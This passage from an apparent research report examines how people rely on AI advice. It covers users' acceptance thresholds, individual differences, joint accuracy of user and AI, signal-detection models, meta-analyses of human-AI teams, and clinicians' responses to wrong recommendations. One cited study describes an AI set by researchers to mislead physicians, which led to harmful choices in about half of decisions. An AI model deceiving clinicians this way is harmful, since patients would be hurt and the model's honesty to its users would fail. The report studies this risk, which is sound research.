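This evidence is limited. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. That is about ten cases across all nine teams, judging from the other figures Gor and colleagues report, so one or two answers could make a team look over-reliant. Weaker teams also got the first pick of AI teammates in each round. If they picked well, their AIs were better and their own answers worse, so they had good reason to accept more of the AI's answers at any given threshold.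 Gor and colleagues also warn that their sample is too small to detect subtle differences between individuals.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of professionals, examined how AI help affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. The effects varied widely, but years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict them. Radiologists who performed worse on their own did not consistently gain more, either. The study measured diagnostic performance, which depends on the radiologist's threshold, her discrimination and the AI's errors. Experience might therefore still predict thresholds, but a hospital could not use it to decide who should get AI help.

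Reliance on AI may rise with experience and then level off. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. People with a little more knowledge were prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern would help explain why simple correlations between experience and reliance are weak. Among the event planners, for example, how often people used generative AI correlated at 0.16 with how much of the AI's plan they used, and did not correlate significantly with whether they asked for it.

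Demographic characteristics have not proved much more useful. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 Americans in which women, Democrats and people who knew more about AI responded more to AI stock market forecasts. A sample that large can reveal group differences far too small to help predict how a particular person will respond. Among the event planners, men were slightly less likely than women to ask for advice, but age, education and employment made no clear difference.

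Even the strongest correlation found among the students would help little in predicting a person's threshold. Suppose thresholds in a department have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a questionnaire correlates with them at 0.44, the same as the correlation between programming knowledge and under-reliance. Knowing an examiner's score would reduce the uncertainty about her threshold from 0.10 to 0.09. Watching her make enough decisions to estimate the threshold with a standard error of 0.10 would reduce it to 0.07. A short trial with belief ratings is therefore a better way to estimate thresholds than a questionnaire, although a questionnaire can still improve the starting guess for someone with few recorded decisions.

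### Users who prefer human advice

Users' stated preference for advice from a person or an AI is a poor predictor of how much the AI's advice will influence them.

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026) describes the experiments in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, an article on a Russian technology news site. Most participants said beforehand that they would prefer a human adviser. Each participant then chose how much to invest, with real money at stake, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice did. In one, Musso and Kappes also measured trust. People who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations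 influenced them no less.

Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular piece of advice looks good. This fits both the distinction between trust and reliance and the results of the event-planning study. In that study, people who found the AI more helpful for planning asked for its advice more often, but no general attitude the researchers measured clearly predicted how much of the advice people used.

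A dislike of AI may still matter at work. The investors received advice whether they wanted it or not, but an employee who prefers to ask a colleague may never open the AI tool. Asking people which adviser they prefer is therefore a reasonable way to predict who will use an optional tool, though not who will catch its mistakes.

Other experiments have found a similar gap between opinion and influence. In Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found AI equally persuasive on everyday moral dilemmas. In Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people who discussed a charitable donation rated AI chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, yet their donations did not differ. Cheung's result is weaker evidence because people who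 received no advice made similar donations. If neither adviser changed what people did, the experiment could not show whether trust affects influence.

For some kinds of advice, human and AI sources may not have equal influence. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people who evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect".

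### Whether a threshold is a stable trait

An organisation can plan around an individual's threshold only if it is stable. If an examiner is lenient on Monday's physiotherapy claims and strict on Tuesday's surgery claims, her average threshold is of little use for predicting how she will handle either type.

The best evidence here that thresholds are stable is that the event planners behaved consistently. Under the same simple model that gave the spread of 28 percentage points, any two of a person's decisions about whether to ask for help correlate at about 0.5. But each person made all four decisions in one session, about the same kind of task. A stable opinion of ChatGPT, or of their own planning ability, would produce the same consistency even if their threshold were not stable.

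There is more evidence that reliance depends on the situation. In the trivia tournaments, teams switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when both AI teammates gave the same right answer, but only 45% of the time when the two disagreed, even if one of them was right. When teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, they adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. These rates differ widely within the same small group of players, but mostly because the players' beliefs about particular answers changed. A person with a fixed threshold would also accept more answers when two AIs agree.

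The medical setting seems to matter as well. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies of AI-assisted diagnosis. The clinicians and the AI agreed on up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably between studies and was greatest for X-rays. With MRI scans, clinicians were strongly attached to their first answers. When the AI correctly contradicted a wrong answer, the odds that they kept it were about seven times the odds that they gave it up. Campagner and colleagues conclude that designers should fit AI systems to their users' expertise and habits of reliance. However, the differences between studies could come from the clinicians, the images or the AI systems, so they don't show that the same clinician would behave differently in another setting.

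Experiments with monetary stakes address thresholds more directly, because a larger penalty for mistakes should raise the threshold even if beliefs stay the same. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

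This shows that the circumstances affect how readily people act on an AI's output. Thresholds could still be a stable trait, in the sense that some users are consistently stricter than others even though each user's threshold changes. Suppose one examiner has a threshold of 0.70 on cheap claims and 0.85 on expensive ones, while her colleague's thresholds are 0.85 and 0.95. Both adjust to the stakes, but he is stricter than she is on both kinds of claim, so a manager could use their thresholds on cheap claims to predict who would be stricter on expensive ones. If their order reversed from one kind of claim to the other, that prediction would be wrong.

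To settle this, researchers would need to measure the same people on different days or on different kinds of task, and record their beliefs each time. Few studies have done so. Colombatto and colleagues studied each person in one session, and Gor and colleagues followed their teams for a few rounds over about two hours. The tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran also recorded a second kind of reliance. On quick-fire questions, teams could let an AI teammate answer by itself or mute it, and one strong team lost points by muting its AIs too readily. Gor and colleagues have released their data, so someone could check whether the teams that were quick to mute an AI were also slow to adopt its answers. But with nine teams, only a correlation above about 0.67 would be statistically significant.

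A retest study must also allow for measurement error, which makes thresholds look less stable than they are. If the measurements are equally precise on both occasions, their correlation is on average the true correlation multiplied by *S*²/(*S*² + *E*²), the same fraction that sets a user's weight in partial pooling. If this fraction is 0.5, even perfectly stable thresholds would show a correlation of only 0.5, and an observed correlation of 0.4 would imply a true one of 0.8. With four times as many decisions per person, the fraction rises to 0.8, and an observed correlation of 0.4 would imply a true one of 0.5.

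## Calculating the reliability of user and AI together

Joint reliability depends on which of the AI's outputs the user accepts, how often those are right, and how often she is right about the rest. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and states high, medium or low confidence in each answer. On her own, the user would be right in 85% of the cases at each confidence level.

| AI's stated confidence | Cases | AI right | User right alone |
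|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 665 (95%) | 595 (85%) |
| Medium | 200 | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) |
| Low | 100 | 55 (55%) | 85 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 850 |

In this example, the user accepts the AI's answer if its stated confidence meets her threshold and otherwise decides alone. If she accepts everything, 880 decisions are right, and if she accepts nothing, 850 are. Accepting the high- and medium-confidence answers gives 665 + 160 + 85 = 910 right decisions. Accepting only the high-confidence answers gives 665 + 170 + 85 = 920, which is 40 more than the AI alone and 70 more than the user alone.

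The threshold with the highest joint reliability also leaves her 300 cases to solve herself. If a wrong decision costs 100 and solving a case costs 5, as in the earlier example, then also accepting the medium-confidence answers adds 1,000 in costs from ten more errors and saves 1,000 in work on 200 cases. The two thresholds therefore have the same total cost, although accepting the medium-confidence answers gives ten fewer right decisions.

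These totals assume the user applies her threshold perfectly. Suppose instead that she has a soft threshold of 0.85 with *k* = 12, and that her belief in each answer matches the AI's real accuracy in that group. She then accepts 77% of the high-confidence answers, 35% of the medium ones and 3% of the low ones, and about 900 decisions are right.

Differences between users also lower the number of right decisions. If three examiners in a department of ten accept everything, four accept only high-confidence answers and three accept nothing, they average 887 right decisions per 1,000 cases. An insurer that assumed all ten behaved like the middle four would expect 920.

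Joint reliability depends on how often a user accepts the AI's answers, but also on which ones she accepts. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the user accepts 70% of its answers, she could be right on anything from 40% to 100% of them. She gets 100% if she accepts only the right answers, and 40% if she accepts all the wrong ones. A low acceptance rate can still rule out some results. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers must do worse than the AI alone, because she rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

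### What shared errors change

The 1,000-case example assumes that the user's accuracy is independent of the AI's confidence. In practice, the cases that make the AI unsure may also be hard for the user. Suppose she is right on 90% of the high-confidence cases, 75% of the medium ones and 70% of the low ones, which still gives her 850 right decisions out of 1,000. If she accepts only the AI's high-confidence answers, the two together now make 885 right decisions. If she accepts the medium ones too, they make 895. The best threshold is therefore lower than before, and the gain over the AI alone shrinks from 40 right decisions to 15.

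The user and the AI can also be wrong on the same cases within a group. This makes no difference to a user who accepts or ignores whole groups, but it limits what she could gain by comparing her answer with the AI's on each case. If their errors are independent within each group of the original example, they are both wrong on about 18 cases, so a user who always knew whose answer to choose would get about 982 right. If their errors overlap as much as their accuracies allow, they are both wrong on 80 cases, and she could get at most 920 right, which she can already do by accepting only the high-confidence answers.

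*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures this overlap as the share of cases where both are wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people and the AI made the same mistake in 10% of cases, compared with about 7% expected if their errors were independent. Some of that excess may come from pooling easy datasets with hard ones.

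Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's forecasting errors were also positively correlated with those of large language models. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently eliminate it.

Byun and Wilder also show why correlated errors matter to a user who doesn't know how good the AI is. If she did know, she could benefit from any useful information it added to her own. If she knows only that its predictions are at least somewhat related to the truth, she can still use them in a way that is sure to help, provided its errors are not positively correlated with hers. The stronger the positive correlation, the better the AI or the worse her own judgement must be before using the AI is sure to help.

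### Combining the AI's output with the user's own evidence

So far we have assumed that the user either takes the AI's answer or ignores it, but she can also treat it as one more piece of evidence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses signal detection theory to calculate how much this can help when the aid has only two outputs, such as an alarm that is on or off.

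Suppose an aid flags claims it classifies as bad, and the examiner looks at each claim herself before paying or refusing it. Here *d*′ measures how well the examiner or the aid tells bad claims from good ones, whereas earlier it measured how well a user tells wrong AI outputs from right ones.

The examiner should require less evidence to refuse a flagged claim than an unflagged one. If the aid flags 69% of bad claims and 31% of good ones, a flag is about 2.2 times as likely on a bad claim as on a good one. If good and bad claims are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, she should refuse a flagged claim unless her own evidence is more than 2.2 times as likely to come from a good claim as from a bad one. She should refuse an unflagged claim only if her evidence is at least 2.2 times as likely to come from a bad claim as from a good one.

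The best gap between the two criteria, measured in logarithms of these likelihood ratios, is

ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) − ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)),

where *h* is the share of bad claims that the aid flags and *f* is the share of good claims that it flags. In the example this comes to 1.6. If bad claims were rarer, or refusing good ones cost more, both criteria would become stricter by the same factor and the gap would stay the same. It also doesn't depend on how good the examiner is. The best gap depends only on the aid's validity, meaning how well its output separates bad claims from good ones.

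Meyer and Kuchar define trust as the ratio of the user's actual gap to the best gap. At a ratio of 0 she ignores the aid, at 1 she gives it the right weight, and at very high ratios she simply does what it indicates. Because this ratio describes behaviour, this report treats it as a measure of reliance.

If the user gives the aid the right weight, the highest *d*′ that the two can reach together is approximately

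*d*′ = √(*d*′<sub>H</sub>² + *d*′<sub>A</sub>² − 0.3 *d*′<sub>H</sub> *d*′<sub>A</sub>),

where H stands for the human and A for the aid. The last term reflects the information lost because the aid gives only a yes or a no. For a user with a *d*′ of 1, Meyer and Kuchar's exact calculations give a joint *d*′ of 1.08 with an aid of 0.5, 1.3 with an aid of 1, and 2.06 with an aid of 2. (The approximation gives 1.05, 1.30 and 2.10.)

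These values are easier to interpret as percentages of right decisions. The table gives those percentages for the case where good and bad claims are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. The user alone would be right 69% of the time. Bold marks the pairs that do worse than the better of the two would alone.

| Aid's *d*′ | Aid alone | Pair with the best gap | Pair with half the best gap | Pair with three times the best gap |
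|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 71% | 70% | **67%** |
| 1 | 69% | 74% | 73% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 85% | **82%** | 84% |

If the user gives the weak aid too much weight, she abandons fairly good evidence of her own for worse evidence, and accuracy falls below the 69% she would reach alone. If she gives the strong aid too little weight, she overrules it on evidence that is usually less reliable than its output, and accuracy falls below the 84% the aid would reach alone. Even perfect weighting adds only a percentage point or two in these two cases, so a moderate mistake can lower accuracy by more than perfect weighting would have raised it. When the user and the aid are equally good, perfect weighting adds more, and no amount of extra weight makes the pair less accurate than either would be alone.

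All of these figures depend on the user and the aid having independent information about each claim. If both work from the same invoice, the benefit will be smaller.

Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments found that people usually give valid aids too little weight and useless ones too much. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured the gap directly. Sixty students judged whether rectangles came from a "long" or a "short" group, with help from a red or green signal. When the task allowed a *d*′ of 1 without help and the aid's *d*′ was 2.3, the students' average gap was 2.0, about half the best gap of 3.9. The students and the aid together had a *d*′ of 2.0, lower than the aid's alone, so the students would have done better by always following the signal.

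Giving the aid the right weight did not guarantee a good result either. When the rectangles allowed a *d*′ of 2.3 and the aid had a *d*′ of only 1, the students' gap matched the best value of 0.7, but their joint *d*′ was 2.1 instead of 2.3. One likely reason is that they did not judge the rectangles as consistently as the calculation assumes.

### How real pairs compare with their better member

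*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are given as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

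When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

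Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The losses could also occur because users give too little weight to the AI's answers. A user who rarely changes her mind stays close to her own accuracy, so the pair loses little accuracy if she is better than the AI but a lot if the AI is better. But this can't explain why the people classifying birds did better with the AI than either did alone, since to do that they had to accept the AI's answer mainly when it was right.

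In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a simple condition for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the clinician never changes an answer the AI agrees with. The pair is right more often than the AI alone only if the clinician is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules the AI, and more often than the clinician alone only if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where she changes her answer to match it. Seven clinical studies show how often each kind of mistake happened.

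In three of the seven studies, the pair was more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone. The clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI in all three, while the AI was more accurate in the other four. In one of these four, clinicians judged the potential for bleeding from short endoscopy videos. The clinicians alone were right 73% of the time, the AI 83% and the pair 78%. Clinicians overruled the AI 1,059 times, and the AI was right in 649 of those cases.

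Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people too reliant on it to correct its errors. But their counts suggest that clinicians relied on the AI too little. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians rejected correct advice that contradicted them 1,339 times and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice only 169 times. They had all answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them more attached to their own answers.

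More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and updated the results on October 26, 2026. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results could also be compared with AI alone, and in these the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

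*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians using a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace, because the results varied widely and most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect of combining them with AI was positive (*g* = 0.19), though the true effect could easily be zero. Still, anyone who claims that adding a human reviewer makes an AI system more reliable should compare the pair with the AI alone as well as with the reviewer alone.

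### Separate thresholds for positive and negative answers

A single threshold treats all of the AI's mistakes as equally bad. *When is using AI the rational choice?* simulates an AI that reads medical images for cancer and is slightly more accurate than the clinician. In its scoring, missing a cancer is 12 units worse than finding it, while a false alarm is 2 units worse than a correct all-clear. If checking lowers the score by 0.2 units and catches 80% of errors, the earlier formula for choosing between accepting and checking says the clinician should accept a positive reading that is at least 87.5% likely to be right, but a negative one only if it is at least 97.9% likely to be right.

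The simulation compares policies for using the AI's advice and gives each one two scores. The first counts only the value of the diagnoses. The second also counts the praise or blame a hospital receives when a later review finds that the AI changed the result. Blame subtracts a further 30 units for a missed cancer that the clinician would have found without the AI, and reviews identify 80% of these cases. Praise adds 5 units for a cancer found because of the AI, but reviews identify only 1% of those. In an illustrative calculation, using the AI raises the value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 units per case, but blame reduces the hospital's total to 0.15, so the hospital is better off without the AI.

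Accepting every reading improves the diagnoses by about 0.04 units per case compared with the clinician alone. If the clinician accepts only high-confidence readings, about 65% of the total, and decides the rest alone, the improvement can reach 0.078 units. The improvement is largest when the AI and the clinician tend to make different errors, as in the 1,000-case example. But in those conditions the AI also causes the most misses that the clinician would have avoided, so the hospital's score is at its worst.

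Separate thresholds avoid most of this conflict. If the clinician accepts confident positive readings but decides all the remaining cases herself, the improvement in diagnoses is still as high as 0.066, and the penalty from blame is close to zero. She gives up some accuracy and has more cases to read, but the AI can no longer cause her to miss a cancer.

In another version, she still accepts confident positive readings but looks at the AI's advice and explanation before deciding the other cases. The diagnoses improve further, but the explanations sometimes lead her to accept a wrong negative reading, and the blame for missing these cases outweighs the benefit to the hospital. Halving the penalty for these misses makes the policy worthwhile again. With the reduced penalty, the hospital also benefits if she decides first and consults the AI only when she is unsure, although the simulation doesn't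 account for the extra work.

The simulation is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting how much a real hospital would gain, because the researchers chose illustrative values for its 42 adjustable settings instead of measuring them in a hospital. They also justify part of the model by claiming that any weighted average of two independent judgements is, on average, more accurate than either alone. This is false when one judgement is much better than the other. If one has a typical error of 1 and the other a typical error of 3, their simple average has a typical error of about 1.6, which is worse than the better judgement alone. Policies that mix the clinician's judgement with the AI's are therefore less certain to help than the simulation suggests. The results for accepting confident readings and deciding the rest alone don't depend on this assumption.

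## Testing what happens when the AI fails

A threshold that works well with an accurate AI can work badly if the AI gets worse while its stated confidence stays the same. Suppose a software update damages the AI in the 1,000-case example. It still marks 700 answers as high confidence, but only 70% of them are now right, down from 95%. Its other answers are as accurate as before. The user, who is right 85% of the time on her own, doesn't notice the change. The table shows how many decisions are right per 1,000 cases.

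| What the user does | AI working normally | AI failing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 880 | 705 |
| Accepts only high-confidence answers | 920 | 745 |
| Checks high-confidence answers, decides the rest alone | 941 | 871 |
| Accepts nothing | 850 | 850 |

Accepting only high-confidence answers gives 40 more right decisions than accepting everything, both before and after the failure. But both policies lose 175 right decisions when the AI fails. The stricter policy doesn't reduce this loss because it screens out only the answers the AI marks as doubtful, and all the new errors are among its high-confidence answers. If those 175 errors had fallen among the medium- and low-confidence answers, the stricter user would still have been right 920 times.

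Checking gives more protection. If the user's checks catch 60% of the errors in the high-confidence group, the rate assumed in the table, she catches 126 of 210 when the AI fails, which raises the total from 745 to 871. To do better than she would alone, she has to catch more than half of these errors, and a new kind of fault may be harder to spot than the errors she is used to. If she caught only 20%, the total would be 787.

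These checks also take effort while the AI is working. If a wrong decision costs 100 and a check costs 2, as in the earlier examples, checking all 700 high-confidence answers is worthwhile even in normal operation. If a check costs 4, it is worthwhile only if the AI is failing more than about 7% of the time. Accepting nothing costs much more. Compared with accepting high-confidence answers unchecked, it loses 70 right decisions per 1,000 cases in normal operation and saves 105 during a failure. It is therefore worthwhile only if the AI is failing more than 40% of the time.

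### Why an average threshold misleads

Suppose that in a department of ten examiners, three accept all of the AI's answers, five accept only high-confidence answers and two accept none. They average 894 right decisions per 1,000 cases when the AI works and 754 when it fails. The average falls by 140, but eight of the examiners lose 175 right decisions each and the other two lose none.

Averaging the examiners' thresholds would give the wrong forecast. Suppose the AI displays its high, medium and low confidence as 95%, 80% and 55%, and the three kinds of examiner accept answers at or above 50%, 85% and 99%. The average threshold is about 77%. An examiner with that threshold would accept high- and medium-confidence answers, and would make 910 right decisions in normal operation and 735 during the failure. A manager who treated the department as ten such examiners would expect too many right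 decisions in normal operation and too few during the failure.

A department with half its thresholds at 0.55 and half at 0.99 would also have an average threshold of 0.77, but its average number of right decisions would fall only from 865 to about 778. In this failure, the fall depends on the share of examiners who accept high-confidence answers without checking them. The fall is 175 times that share, which is 140 for the first department and about 88 for this one.

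The manager could persuade the three most lenient examiners to accept only high-confidence answers. This would raise the department's average by 12 whether or not the AI was failing, but the failure would still lower it by 140. If all eight examiners who accept high-confidence answers checked them first, the average during the failure would rise from 754 to about 855.

### When caution doesn't help

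In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) found in a simulation that lower reliance thresholds made the user and AI together more vulnerable, and they called the threshold critical to robustness. The 1,000-case example gives the same result, but only because its user is more accurate than the failing AI. The simulated user is also more accurate by default, at 90% to the AI's 80%.

Suppose the user in the example is right only 70% of the time. If she accepts nothing, she makes 700 right decisions. If she accepts everything, she makes 880 while the AI works and 705 when it fails. Accepting only high-confidence answers gives 875 and 700. The lowest threshold is therefore her best in both conditions, though only barely during the failure. A user who is right 60% of the time gains much more from it during the failure, making 705 right decisions by accepting everything and 600 by accepting nothing.

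The size of the fall can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. The AI's failure can't affect the decisions of the user who is right 70% of the time and accepts nothing, but she does worse than if she had accepted everything throughout.

Accepting a group of answers becomes harmful only if a failure brings the AI's accuracy on them below the user's own. If accuracy in the high-confidence group had fallen to 90% instead of 70%, the original user would still have made more right decisions by accepting those answers (885) than by working alone (850). The claim that cautious users are safer therefore depends on how accurate those users are without the AI on the cases where it is likely to fail.

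### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People who don't accept an AI's answer can sometimes decline to answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle. The language model almost always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the conditions that offered no reward for accuracy, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

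In another of the experiments, people without the AI or a reward declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got the other 40% wrong. With the AI, they got 87% wrong. Most of the additional wrong answers replaced an "I don't know", but some replaced an answer that would have been right.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation, which their confidence ratings allow, is that people believed the AI too readily but still required as much confidence as before. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile for anyone who felt more than 50% sure. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people in these conditions averaged 38 on a scale of 0 to 100 without the AI and 74 with it.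 Someone who felt 74% sure had good reason to answer even if her threshold hadn't dropped.

The rewards and penalties made people somewhat more careful. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the same incentives raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7% and accuracy from 7% to 14%. In an earlier version that stated the rule only once, accuracy rose, but people with the AI said "I don't know" hardly more often.

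A cost-benefit account predicts this response to stakes, but Johnson found the opposite with made-up diseases. One difference is that Marcoccia and colleagues charged people for each wrong answer, while Johnson's participants could only earn or miss a bonus at the end. The response was still far too small, because even with the reminders, people who had the AI got 16% of questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions under the payment rule. People without the AI lost about 3 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing.

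### Clinicians given wrong advice

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested a worst case, in which the AI was set to mislead physicians. The physicians made harmful choices in 49% of decisions with this AI, compared with 2% with a helpful one.

Clinicians also accept many plain mistakes. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 short fictional cases with AI recommendations. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, even though they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right.

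Before seeing the feedback, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale. Despite these doubts, they often followed the wrong advice, as users with a low threshold would. But most participants were nurses, whose usual work may not include judging diagnoses, and the study did not measure how well participants would have done without the AI.

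Doctors can also improve on bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. That advantage disappeared for patients with many abnormal test results and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. An AI with a good average record can therefore still be weak on an identifiable group of cases, much like the failing AI in the example.

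The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians four to six of these complex cases each, and a panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, though this difference could be due to chance. Always following the recommendation would have resulted in one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time.

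Many physicians chose a neighbouring treatment instead of simply accepting or ignoring the recommendation, for example by keeping the recommended amount of fluid but changing the drugs. Physicians with the AI chose neighbouring treatments less often than unaided physicians when the advice was good (21% against 49%) and more often when it was poor (39% against 26%), though the second difference was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be among the best than treatments further away.

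A model in which users only accept or reject would not capture this. It may also depend on the kind of decision, because a slightly wrong dose is close to a better one, while a wrong diagnosis may not be close to the right one. The physicians still over-relied on the AI to some extent. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that treatment from 8% to 27%, with no clear difference between good and poor advice.

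It is also hard to tell whether a user followed wrong advice or made the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was visible (57%) and 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%).

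The comparison suggests that most of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, and the difference between 57% and 40% was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who listed the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, but the adjudicators who marked the diagnoses did not know which doctors had seen its suggestions.

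The results look different for an AI with a low error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), and the final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93 of the 120. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. Pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one only 12 times, while 477 diagnoses across the trial went from wrong to right.

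The counts imply that pathologists had been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the 12 cases where they gave up a right diagnosis are at least 31% of those where they could have resisted. They were not especially good at resisting wrong advice. The AI did little harm mainly because it was seldom wrong, and because the pathologists had usually been wrong without it in the cases where it was.

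Training and experience help only partly. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors did significantly worse than those who could consult an error-free version. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong advice overturned a right judgement in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to worsen their effect on accuracy.

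*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues that found the largest effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate how much accuracy the radiologists lost compared with working alone.

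### Applying these results to ordinary use

The AI was wrong in 52% of cases in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, on 30% of the later mammograms and on nearly all the film questions. Few organisations would keep using an AI that was wrong so often.

The share of decisions that the AI spoils therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong, as well as on how often people accept its wrong advice. If the clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, then in every 100 recommendations they would accept between two and three wrong ones and reject about 16 right ones. Rejecting good advice would be the more common mistake.

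They probably wouldn't behave the same way, however, because people who expect fewer errors need stronger evidence before they reject an answer. User A in the signal detection example caught 70% of wrong outputs in a test where 44% of outputs were wrong. If she knew that error rate, her threshold was 0.50. With the same threshold and discrimination, she would catch about 7% of the errors made by an AI she knew to be wrong only 5% of the time. If that AI's error rate then rose to 44% without her knowing, she would accept about 41 wrong answers per 100 outputs, compared with 13 in the test.

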